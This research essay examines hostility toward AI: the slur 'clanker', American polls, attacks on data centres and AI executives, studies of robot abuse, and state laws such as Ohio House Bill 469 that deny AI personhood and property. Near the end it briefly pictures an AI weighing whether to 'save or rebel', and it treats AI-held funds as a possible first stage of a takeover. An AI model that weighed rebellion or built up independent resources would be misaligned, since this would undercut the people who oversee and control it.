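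"Clanker" does not meet these definitions because its usual target is not a person. Many people argue instead that a robot cannot feel insulted, which is a weaker reason because a racial slur is still a slur when nobody from the group hears it. Under Nunberg's definition, even proof that chatbots had hurt feelings would not make "clanker" a slur unless people also came to regard chatbots as persons.

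Insults for AI users fit the definition of a slur only slightly better than insults for AI do. They target people, but using a chatbot is a consumer choice, unlike ethnicity. The exceptions are words modelled on existing slurs, such as "cogsucker", which imitates a homophobic one. "Wireback" and "tinskin" similarly imitate slurs for Mexican immigrants and Native Americans, though they are aimed at machines.

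"Clanker" does have one feature of a slur, since people treat it as taboo, or pretend to. Fritinancy's *Word of the week* describes Star Wars fans arguing over whether "clanka" is more acceptable than "clanker" with a "hard R", a distinction borrowed from arguments about the n-word. Others write "the C-word", and both jokes work only if the audience knows how people treat real slurs.

#### The Tartu study

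Mütt's thesis is the most detailed study of the argument so far. Mütt analysed 20 English-language articles and 177 items from 22 Reddit communities. The Reddit items were 118 passages in which people argued about the words and 59 memes, rankings and similar material. Mütt aimed to study how people argue, not to count how many hold each opinion. Mütt chose the passages because they contained arguments, so people who use the word without thinking about it hardly appear.

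The press called "clanker" a slur more readily in headlines than in the articles themselves. In 13 of the 20 articles, the headline used the label without hedging, but the text was less definite, for instance attributing the label to someone else or calling the word slang. Readers who saw only the headlines would therefore have thought the question was more settled than the journalists did.

Reddit users proposed their own tests for what counts as a slur. One user required that the word target a group, that the group suffer violence and oppression, and that membership be hard to change. Another argued that words become slurs through contemptuous use, citing an insulting word for Pakistanis that is formed much like harmless words for other nationalities. On that view, "clanker" could become a slur later, and some users wanted to stop using it before it did.

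Many people who agreed that "clanker" was not a slur still thought nobody should use it. Some said that using such a word makes a person crueller, whatever it is aimed at, and Mütt found that other users seldom answered this argument in detail. Opponents of AI also worried that their movement would be easy to dismiss if it sounded racist. Some users thought there was nothing to discuss, because they had hardly ever seen the words and suspected that somebody was planting them to stir up a panic.

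### What people say they mean

Most people who post about clankers would say they are joking. Most of the viral videos are at least partly comic, and Tan describes the most popular type as sketches set a few decades from now in which robots are second-class citizens. When Fox News announced that "clanker" had become an official slur, one Star Wars community on Reddit was delighted that the media had fallen for the joke.

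Others are angry, chiefly about work and bad service. Prospect quotes a typical message, "Them clankers taking all our jobs." Jay Pinkert, a marketing manager in Texas, told Tan that he tells ChatGPT to "stop being a clanker" when its answers don't help, because people talk to chatbots as if they were human and need to express frustration when they go wrong. In a Rolling Stone article republished by Rolling Stone India, language experts saw the new insults as cultural pushback against AI development. One of them, the linguist Nicole Holliday, has described the insults as "punching up", according to Mütt. That description makes sense if the real target is a large company, but it fits poorly when the target is a stranded delivery robot.

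#### Racism with a permitted target

The most serious criticism is that the jokes let people enjoy racist language without the consequences. Sketches feature humans-only drinking fountains and fathers appalled that a daughter has brought home a robot. Student Life describes this as "reenacting the rhythms of racism". The culture writer Hajin Yoo told Tan that she understood wanting to be mean to AI, but that the word soon became a play on slurs for minorities. Kerr and Gueye argue in *Rage Against the Machine* that such language in education reinforces social hierarchies even though the machine feels nothing.

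Some evidence suggests that anti-AI slurs can express racial prejudice. Mütt found that some people used anti-AI words as substitutes for racial slurs, and that many users objected to this. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) found that people dehumanized robots resembling members of marginalized groups more than robots resembling white people. So prejudice against people can carry over to machines that look like them, though this may not apply to a phone chatbot, which has no face.

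But not all the sketches come from people outside the group they mock. The one about the robot boyfriend, which has over 7.7 million views, is by a young Black man. He plays a father who coughs "clanker" into his fist while questioning his daughter's date, and viewers could take it as a satire of bigots. One Reddit user in Mütt's study thought that calling "clanker" a slur was insulting to people who have to live with real slurs.

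If the criticism is right, much of the talk about clankers is not about AI and is not evidence of how people feel about machines. A racist who enjoys the sketches, for example, may have no opinion on whether an AI should keep its savings.

#### A rival group or a power drill

Aleksic and Ronacher disagree about how the insult "clanker" affects the status of AI. Aleksic argues that using it makes robots an outgroup and so treats them like an ethnic group. In Aleksic's view, people cannot dehumanize something without first raising it to the human level, so those who say "clanker" give robots more personality than they have.

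Ronacher (2026), in *Clanker*, uses the word for the opposite purpose. He wants a mechanical-sounding word that keeps responsibility with people. He dislikes "agent", the industry's usual term for an AI that carries out tasks, because an agent can make decisions and take the blame. If his coding tool submits a change to a project, he says, he submitted it. He compares insulting a language model to swearing at a car. He calls the sketches about segregation horrible and says he will find another word if that use takes over.

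Both are probably right about different speakers. People swear at cars and printers without believing that they have minds, so an insult alone does not make a machine a member of a group, and Aleksic's argument is too strong as a general rule. It fits the sketches much better, because their robots have families, fall in love and suffer discrimination together. Some people also apologize in advance to future robot rulers for having used the C-word. They are mostly joking, but the joke only makes sense if people imagine robots that remember an insult to their kind.

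Ronacher's attitude may be worse than hostility for an AI that has money. He is not hostile to AI, which he uses every day and finds astonishingly useful. But he thinks a coding assistant needs no civil rights, and he regards concern for the welfare of models as harmful because it blurs the line between people and things. He leaves open that some future system might deserve moral consideration. Someone who saw current systems this way would presumably find a bank account for a coding assistant as odd as one for a power drill, and could empty it without any resentment because it would seem like bookkeeping.

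### Contempt more than envy

"Clanker" and "slop" express contempt. "Clanker" suggests a noisy, primitive machine, and "slop" suggests something worthless. Sam Kirchner, who organized a protest outside OpenAI's office in August 2025, complained to Tan that "clanker" implies that the machines don't work, when the danger is that they might get better. If people saw AI as an envied outgroup, their insults would probably accuse it of being cold, cunning or too powerful. The BIAS map survey linked attack much more closely to contempt than to envy.

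The use of anti-AI slurs does not show that the public holds AI in contempt. People in Wu and colleagues' study rated language models as more competent than humans, so the insult may be a way of belittling a machine they find impressive. Complaints about lost jobs also fit a view of AI as a rival better than a view of it as junk. And the mockery is much better suited to a phone line that cannot understand callers than to an AI that has made a fortune, for which people might need a different word.

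There is little evidence on whether anti-AI slurs affect how people behave. The closest study, *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018), predates the widespread use of "clanker" by seven years. It examined messages to robots with Twitter accounts, such as the humanoid Sophia, and counted them as abusive if they were sexually objectifying, racist, violent or generally insulting. People who abused robots tended to be more antisocial toward other people as well. The sample was only 40, and the link could reflect a general tendency to be rude rather than an effect of abusing robots.

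Ladak and colleagues found that bias against AI has little to do with prejudice against human groups. However, they measured moral concern rather than rudeness, so the two studies may be describing different people.

The reaction to Anthropic's ban shows that some people think cruelty to a model matters in itself. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain" is not acceptable. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, does not believe that language models are conscious but thought the ban was probably a good idea anyway.

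No experiment seems to have tested whether calling an AI a clanker makes people more willing to harm it or take its money. An effect is possible, because students in Bandura's experiment gave human victims stronger shocks after overhearing an insult. The Trust game would be a simple way to look for one, by calling the AI "the clanker" in half of the instructions and counting how many second movers repay it. Japan might be a better place to try this than the United States, because Americans rarely repaid an AI even without an insult, which leaves less room for a drop.

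## Who and what anti-AI hostility targets

A person who calls a chatbot a clanker may be angry at the chatbot or at the company that uses it to answer the phone. The difference matters for AI property because anger at companies endangers an AI's savings mainly while a company holds them, whereas anger at AI itself would endanger them in any trust or bank account. Opinion polls and the attacks of 2025 and 2026 are better evidence of what people are angry at than slurs are, because pollsters ask about each grievance separately and attackers have to choose a target.

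### Worry, dislike, rules and data centres

People can worry about AI without disliking it, or want strict rules for a product they use every day. Recent American polls measured these attitudes separately. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,397 adults in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of one survey, with 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise—and it's starting to turn violent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll of voters.

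| Attitude | Question | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | How concerned are you about AI? | 80% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University, March |
| Worry | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly | AP-NORC, September |
| Dislike | Is your view of AI positive or negative? | 46% negative, 26% positive | NBC News, March |
| Pessimism | What will AI's impact on the US be over the next 10 years? | 39% negative, 18% positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
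| Wish for rules | Has the government done too little, too much or the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
| Opposition to data centres | Would you oppose or support new data centres in your area? | 61% oppose, 14% support | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |

Worry about AI is much more common than dislike of it. AI was still very unpopular in the NBC poll, where only the Democratic Party and Iran were less popular. Support for more regulation is even weaker evidence of hostility than worry is, since most people who want restaurants inspected enjoy eating out.

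The summer's rise in opposition to data centres had little to do with views of AI. Between the two rounds of the Annenberg survey, held within four months of each other, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change that could be due to chance. Differences between the samples cannot explain the rise in opposition, because 1,241 people answered both rounds.

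Heavy AI users opposed local data centres almost as often (60%) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64%), although heavy users were far less likely to expect AI to be bad for the country (29% against 54%). The two attitudes still overlap somewhat, since adults under 30 were both the most opposed to data centres (70%) and the most pessimistic about AI (47%).

Quinnipiac asked people who opposed an AI data centre in their community about three possible reasons. Electricity costs were a reason for 72% of them, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. People might make the same complaints about an aluminium smelter. None of the three reasons concerned AI itself, so the poll could not identify people who opposed the data centre because they hated the technology.

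Opinions of AI vary widely depending on which effect pollsters ask about. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to help medical research, but 58% expected it to harm employment and 69% privacy. People who expect medical benefits from AI could still resent it as a rival, just as majorities have often relied on doctors from minorities they disliked. But AI's effects on jobs and privacy depend largely on what employers and technology firms choose to do with it.

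People's own explanations differ on whether companies or machines are the problem. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to some of the AP-NORC respondents for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A science teacher in Utah was angry at companies and blamed a government that will "allow these companies to do whatever they want". A truck driver in Minnesota feared self-driving trucks running up and down his motorway day and night, though he did not say he hated them.

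Two results come closer to hostility toward AI itself. Eighty percent of Quinnipiac's respondents would refuse a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Both are objections to AI having power over people. An AI that owned a firm or a block of flats would have such power, as an employer or landlord. Neither poll asked about ownership, but these two answers are probably more relevant to it than the general figures for concern.

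Anger may matter more than worry, because anger accounted for the link between envy and attack in BIAS map research. Nolan reports a Gallup poll in which the share of Generation Z (born from about 1997) who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, while excitement fell from 36% to 22%. Gallup attributed these changes to fear that AI is destroying entry-level jobs.

These results are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, in which 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% said that the products made them nervous. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while in Japan, South Korea, India and Nigeria more than 60% expected the opposite. People in Japan were also more willing to repay an AI's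 trust in the economic games. Two results from one country are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people who do not expect AI to make them poorer treat it better.

### Data centres and laboratories

Most opposition to data centres is peaceful, and much of it works. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 proposed projects, worth a combined $98 billion, between April and June 2025. Police have arrested some protesters. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far*, counted the American arrests up to early August and found that most of those arrested had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules". Several candidates who had called for curbs on data centres won in the November midterm elections.

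The largest confrontation so far took place in Amsterdam on 6 November 2026, when several hundred activists occupied the building site of a planned Microsoft data centre, according to AFP's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). International Business Times' *Backlash Against Data Centers Grows* (2026) describes the occupation as part of two days of action, with 16 protests planned in 16 countries. Stop Dirty Data Centers, the coalition behind the protests, said it wanted large projects to stop until governments had set clear rules, but did not oppose building data centres as such. Pure Data Centres, which owns the site and plans to invest more than $1 billion in it, asked the activists to leave safely and discuss their concerns. Microsoft said it understood people's worries but did not condone unlawful acts.

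The protest later turned violent, and police arrested hundreds of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. Police also seized items they suspected were stolen from the site. This is the only hint of theft among the reported incidents; the rest involved protest, damage and threats. Even if the suspicion is right, the goods belonged to a company or its builders, and the organizers had called for a pause in construction, which brought nobody financial gain.

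An attack in Montreal in September looks somewhat more like hostility to AI itself. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports that about ten people damaged a building of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, and a nearby AI company's building. Someone painted "burn the data centers" on a wall. The vandals are not known to have given any other reason. Wilkins attributes the attack to people whom elected officials had ignored.

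Mila is a research institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that advanced AI could be dangerous. If the vandals meant to punish companies for profiting from AI, Mila was an odd choice. They seem to have lumped together everyone who works on the technology. If the public also treated reckless and cautious laboratories alike, it might not distinguish a law-abiding AI from a dangerous one either, but ten vandals don't represent the public.

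### Company leaders

On 10 April 2026 a man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then went to the company's headquarters, where police arrested him. Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026). California also charged him with attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty.

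If prosecutors are right, his motives combined the two kinds of hostility, because he feared what AI would do and attacked the people building it. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes court documents describing a paper found on him that opposed both AI and "the executives of various AI companies" and warned of "our impending extinction". Local News Matters adds that the paper called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses.

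Attacking people rather than AI systems makes sense for someone who wants to stop AI. An executive can be frightened and can cancel a project, while a model with copies in many buildings is hard to damage and impossible to intimidate. So an attack on a person is weak evidence that the attacker has nothing against AI. It may only show that he thinks people still control it.

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after a man threatened to attack its offices. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over gunfire near the property, but it is unclear whether the gunfire was related to him. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. One man allegedly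 threatened the children of Anthropic's staff as "punishment" for an alleged theft.

The word "punishment" makes that threat an example of moral violence. If a company built an AI and then set it free with savings of its own, the accusation of theft might also pass to the AI, and people could then present taking the AI's savings as recovering stolen goods.

The AI industry's statements may add to the anger. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive makes people desperate. Nolan notes that AI executives have spent years telling the public that their products might cause mass unemployment or human extinction. On this account, the attackers believed the companies' warnings. This is only a partial explanation, since many millions of people heard the same warnings and attacked nobody.

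### Local officials

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone shot at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reports that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". City planners had approved a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood on 1 April, according to ABC News (2026). Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had made no arrests by the next day, according to The Washington Times (2026).

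The note's three words contain no complaint about AI, and a councillor has no say over what software a data centre runs. The attack looks more like the violence that sometimes accompanies fights over land than hostility toward AI. Other cases of intimidation followed. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials across the country and arrests of residents at public meetings.

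Threats of this kind could still affect AI property, because frightened officials may give opponents what they want. A council is doing its job if it refuses a permit because it fears its voters, but if it refuses because it fears a gunman, it has let one person decide. The project's owner, whether a company or an AI, loses in both cases.

### Robots and driverless cars

Driverless cars and robots should be the best test of hostility to machines, since they are AI systems that people meet in the street. But the most prominent attacks on them were part of protests against immigration raids. In June 2025, demonstrators in Los Angeles set fire to several cars belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, which had no part in the raids. Some people pointed out that the cars carry cameras and that police can ask for the footage, but an expensive, empty car is also easy to burn without hurting anyone.

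Earlier attacks on Waymo's cars were more clearly connected to the technology. In Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing its cars, police recorded about 20 cases of harassment in the two years to the end of 2018. One resident who had harassed the cars told the New York Times that he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake". He was objecting to the company's experiment on his street, and the car was the part of it he could reach.

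#### Who abuses robots

Researchers have studied robot abuse since the 2000s, mostly with small samples. The clearest observations come from a shopping mall in Japan, where children blocked a robot's path, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. In a study published in 2016, Tatsuya Nomura, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues interviewed 23 of these children, aged five to nine. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed abusing it. Most thought of the robot as humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

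Being humanlike does not necessarily protect a robot from abuse. The robot's reactions were part of the fun for these children, which fits the idea that some cruelty needs a victim with a mind. But the children were very young and had no grievance against robots as a group, so an adult with a reason to dislike AI might behave differently.

Other experiments suggest that people treat a robot less harshly when they believe it has a mind. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot that they had just played a game with. People hesitated for about 35 seconds if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable, and about 12 seconds if it had been neither. In 2018 Merel Keijsers and Bartneck had people talk to a robot on a screen, and those who saw less mind in it answered it more aggressively. How humanlike the robot was did not predict aggression by itself, and people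 don't necessarily see a mind in a humanlike robot.

Adults who abuse robots, like those in the Twitter study, tend to be antisocial toward people as well. This literature mainly concerns impulsive cruelty by children and by a disagreeable minority of adults. It has little bearing on a legislature that wants an AI's savings, because a bank balance has no reactions to reward a bully and no face to make a sympathetic person hesitate.

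The researchers in the Japanese mall reduced the abuse by programming the robot to predict when abuse was likely and to move away in time, without needing to make the children like it. Guards, witnesses and a working police force might similarly protect an AI's equipment from people who still despised it.

### Whether damage to companies is damage to AI wealth

Attacks on companies' machines can arguably be read as attacks on AI-controlled wealth. An AI does its work in a data centre, so wrecking one destroys the AI's means of earning, whoever owns it. If AIs come to own anything, much of it will probably be computing equipment, because it is useful for almost any goal an AI might have. And someone who attacks a laboratory because they fear human extinction would have no reason to spare the building if an AI owned it.

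This reading is weak because using a thing is different from controlling it. Today a company decides which models run in a data centre, collects the income and can switch everything off. No AI lost money when vandals broke Mila's windows. Many of the disputed buildings do not exist yet, so blocking one takes nothing that an AI already has.

If AI were the real target, people should also object more to a data centre when they know it is for AI. In two polls taken at about the same time, opposition was only a little higher when the question mentioned AI. Among people who took a side, 73% opposed an "AI data center" in Quinnipiac's March poll, and 70% opposed "new data centers" in Annenberg's. The comparison is rough, since the polls differed in method and most people probably assume by now that any new data centre is for AI.

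Brian Merchant, a journalist and critic of the industry, reads the hostility as opposition to large technology companies. Merchant (2026), in *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*, groups data centres with two other unpopular technologies, Flock's surveillance cameras and Meta's AI-equipped glasses. On this reading, all three involve powerful firms imposing technology on people who did not ask for it. Merchant also cites a Heatmap poll from August in which 75% of Americans opposed a data centre where they live.

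Merchant has also written a book about the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They often spared the machines of employers who paid the customary rates, so they objected to how employers used the machines. The polls and protesters' stated reasons mostly support a similar view of the present backlash. The Altman case is the clearest exception, because the accused man allegedly feared AI itself, and the graffiti in Montreal may be another.

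### If AIs held the assets themselves

Hostility to companies would not simply vanish if AIs became owners. Each grievance would carry over to a different extent.

Complaints about a data centre's electricity use, water use and noise concern the building, so they would still apply if an AI owned it. They are also the easiest to settle, since the AI could pay for new power lines or share its income with the neighbours, as a sensible company might. It could have more trouble offering jobs, which 77% of those who supported a local data centre in Quinnipiac's poll gave as a reason.

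Anger about lost work could grow. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the company keeps the saved wage and gets most of the blame. If an AI kept its own wages, people could see that it had the money the clerk used to earn. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned about their own. If many of the unconcerned workers lost their jobs to wage-earning AIs, the AIs would be a more direct target for anger than shareholders are, and they might have fewer political allies.

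People who fear human extinction from AI would have the most reason to target AI property, because they would see an AI with its own funds as the first stage of a takeover. Very few of them have been violent, but their concern overlaps with the wish for human control over AI that about eight in ten Americans share. A bill to confiscate AI savings could appeal to people who have that wish but don't hate AI.

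Attackers might also continue to target people. The most serious violence of 2026 was directed at Altman and Gibson. An AI that owned property would also depend on people, such as a trustee, a lawyer or a banker. Threatening them could do more harm than breaking a window, because an AI whose trustee has resigned in fear may be unable to defend its assets in court.

The direct risk from sabotage is probably small. Suppose that each year one data centre in a thousand is attacked and loses a tenth of its equipment. The expected loss is then 0.01% a year before insurance. In the earlier example of an AI saving for 20 years, the break-even risk was about 3.4% a year, some 340 times higher. The sabotage figures are invented, but the expected loss would have to be hundreds of times larger for vandalism alone to change such an AI's plans.

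Local political opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data-centre projects in three months of 2025, far more than any plausible estimate of what vandals have destroyed. Opponents mostly won by lawful means, and they prevented new construction without taking existing property. If an AI wanted to own data centres, companies' experience so far suggests that refused permits would be a more likely obstacle than vandalism.

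Much also depends on whether the authorities keep protecting property that the public dislikes. So far they mostly have. Prosecutors brought heavy charges in the Altman case, and Dutch police arrested hundreds in Amsterdam. But Merchant mentions a grand jury that declined to indict a man recorded on camera destroying Flock's surveillance equipment. One refusal proves little, and the jurors may have cared more about privacy than about the company. An AI owner would have more to fear from repeated refusals than from a single attacker, since each refusal would lead others to expect no punishment.

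## Whether the law and the public accept AI ownership

Police and prosecutors defend data centres because companies own them. Governments that set out to rob a minority have usually had to remove its members' legal protection as owners first. In November 1941, for example, the German government decreed that Jews living abroad lost their citizenship and property, and it counted many of the people it had deported as living abroad. AI systems have no such protection, because American law treats them as things, and things cannot own property. Since 2022 several states have passed laws to keep it that way.

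### The state laws

According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills that would deny AI legal personhood, declare it incapable of consciousness or do something similar. Four of those states have passed one, and Idaho was the first. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned fellow legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

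| State | What the measure does | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, nature and objects | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" in state law | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognize AI personhood | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
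| Oklahoma | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026; not law by September |
| Ohio | Denies AI personhood, property and company office | Unlikely to pass before the session ends in December 2026 |
| Missouri | Closely resembles Ohio's bill | Pending in June 2026; not law by September |
| South Carolina, Washington | Copy Utah's list of excluded things | Pending in June 2026; not law by September |
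| Wisconsin | Denies AI marriage and all other legal rights | Not law by September 2026 |
| Kentucky | Denies AI personhood and bars its use as a shield from criminal liability | A legislator announced it in September 2026 |

Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, and the vote in Tennessee was 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. Oklahoma's bill then stalled, judging by AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), which still counted only four states with such laws on 1 September. In Ohio, Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported in November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline, in which case House Bill 469 would lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

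Most of the sponsors have been Republicans, but the Kentucky proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

The four laws differ in strength. North Dakota's bill originally banned personhood for AI, animals and corporations, but Liebman notes that legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law is also only a definition. If either state wanted to let registered AI systems hold bank accounts, it could pass a statute giving them that right without calling them persons. Utah would probably have to repeal its ban on recognizing AI personhood first. That ban might also stop Utah's courts from honouring an AI's title to property in a state that allowed AI ownership.

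AIs had no rights in any of these states beforehand, so the laws removed none. According to AI Frontiers, the laws' main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own authority, as American judges arguably could otherwise do.

### Ohio House Bill 469

The Ohio bill deals with property most directly, in two sentences in section 1357.05. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill, *H. B. No. 469*, in the Ohio General Assembly in September 2025. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and bar them from marrying, managing a company or being liable for harm.

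The provision bars legal recognition of an AI as capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", such as land, financial accounts and digital assets. It assigns everything "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. That person can be a company but not another AI.

If a translation firm in Columbus runs an AI agent that earns $50,000, the money legally belongs to the firm. The firm can spend it, and the agent has no claim. If a hacker steals the money, the firm can go to the police and sue the thief. If the state of Ohio takes it, the firm can demand compensation, because the US Constitution forbids governments to take private property for public use without paying for it. The law therefore protects the AI's earnings from strangers and the state about as well as it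 protects any company's money, but it doesn't protect them from the company itself.

The Ohio bill differs from the laws that dispossessed human minorities. California's Alien Land Law of 1913 barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, and the state could take land they acquired in breach of it. The Ohio bill would give the state nothing, so a need for money would not be a reason for the legislature to pass it. The bill would benefit the companies that run AIs, which already have the money.

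A law that protects an AI's earnings only from outsiders would do little to reassure an AI deciding whether to save or rebel. Under House Bill 469, the AI's risk of losing everything would depend almost entirely on the operator's choices, which no court would review on the AI's behalf. An operator that wanted a willing worker might still keep its promises out of self-interest.

The bill is also vague about who the responsible person is. The translation firm might rent its agent from a software company, which built it on a California laboratory's model. The laboratory developed the AI, the software company deployed it and the firm operates it, so each could claim the $50,000. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's legislature, repeats the bill's wording without settling the question.

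The word "managed" causes a bigger problem if read literally, because if a pension fund used an AI to manage its investments, the pensioners' assets would belong to whoever ran the AI. No court is likely to accept that reading, but the loose drafting suggests that the author was thinking much more about who should answer for an AI's actions than about property.

### What the sponsors wanted

Smith, Caviola and Alexander's research supports that impression. They found four main motives behind the bills: religion, human liability, child safety and a reaction against environmentalism.

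Claggett cites the doctrine that only humans bear the image of God. Comparing AI to a talking donkey, he said that the ability to speak "does not make the donkey a human". He also told NPR that he wants to stop people and companies from shifting blame to their software (Kaste, 2026, *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*). He hopes enough state laws will persuade Congress to pass a national ban.

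Child safety was one of several concerns behind a Tennessee bill. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) presents it as a response to companies appointing robots as chief executives, chatbots appearing on election ballots, and deaths linked to AI companions. Smith and colleagues find the argument about children especially weak, since a child can become just as attached to a chatbot that has no legal status.

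The early bills hardly concerned AI and mostly opposed the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and forests as persons. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state representative proposed a ban on legal personhood that covered AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The bill included AI mainly because it copied Utah's law, which already did.

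#### Whether hostility was among the motives

Hostility to AI is not among the four motives, but some sponsors expressed fear. "We don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences," Nichols said (Kalantry 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*). This fear of losing standing is close to what intergroup threat theory calls symbolic threat. In North Dakota, Cole Christensen said he introduced his bill because groups like the World Economic Forum wanted to phase out Congress and state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*. His complaint was about the people he thought would use AI to replace elected government.

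Other sponsors seemed to find the matter too obvious to feel strongly about. Cody Maynard of Oklahoma said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. This attitude fits the view that people would take AI property without guilt, but gives little support to the view that envy would motivate them.

Liebman argues that laws defining animals, nature and machines as nonpersons are dangerous whatever their sponsors felt, because they make them exploitable and so help to justify violence against them. He bases this on a close reading of the statutes and legislative debates, which does not show that anyone treated AI or a forest worse because of the laws. Denying personhood may do more harm when the victims have some legal protection to lose.

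Liebman and Kalantry also point out that Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, described it as limiting personhood to human beings, yet the laws in Idaho and Utah both keep corporations as legal persons. That exception is politically useful because shareholders don't have to worry that their companies will lose personhood next.

Smith and colleagues found almost no organized opposition to the bills. If property owners had seen a threat to AI's legal status as a threat to their own, we would expect some business groups to have objected. This is weak evidence, since the bills confiscated nothing, but it supports Katja Grace's worry that a clear enough boundary around the targeted group lets everyone outside it feel safe.

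### What the public thinks

Legislators lose nothing by voting to deny rights that AI does not have, so the lopsided votes are a poor guide to public opinion. Surveys have measured opinion on legal rights for AI more directly, but they have rarely covered property.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked online participants about 11 rights that future autonomous machines might have. Participants mostly opposed these rights, except protection from cruelty, which they supported. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI.

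A newer poll gives a similar figure for a group that should be unusually sympathetic to AI. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) covers 353 adults who had turned to AI for emotional support. It found that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, such as protections and obligations, 8% thought AIs should eventually have rights like those of humans, 34% thought they should never have any, and 20% were not sure. The margin of error was nearly seven points, so it is unclear whether more of these users favoured limited rights or none.

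These figures may be weak evidence about whether people accept AI ownership. Many people want the law to punish those who torture dogs, but almost none of them think dogs should own property. A respondent who supports "limited rights" for AI may likewise be thinking only of protection from cruelty. Consistent with this, people in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were more willing to give AIs legal protection than autonomy.

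However, the strong support in the same survey for holding AIs accountable might lead some people toward accepting AI ownership, since an AI can pay damages only if it has money. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum told Kaste that the law could recognize AIs as "limited-purpose legal persons" that can own shares, write cheques and be sued. But a fund for compensating an AI's victims is more like compulsory car insurance than savings, and people who approved of it might still object if the AI spent the money on itself.

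A useful survey would describe an AI that had earned money through lawful work, then ask whether the law should let it keep the money and, if not, who should get it. Some respondents should read about a company or a foreign investor instead, to show how much of the resistance is specific to AI. Respondents who chose "the company that made it" would be agreeing with Ohio's approach, while those who chose "the public" would be closer to supporting expropriation.

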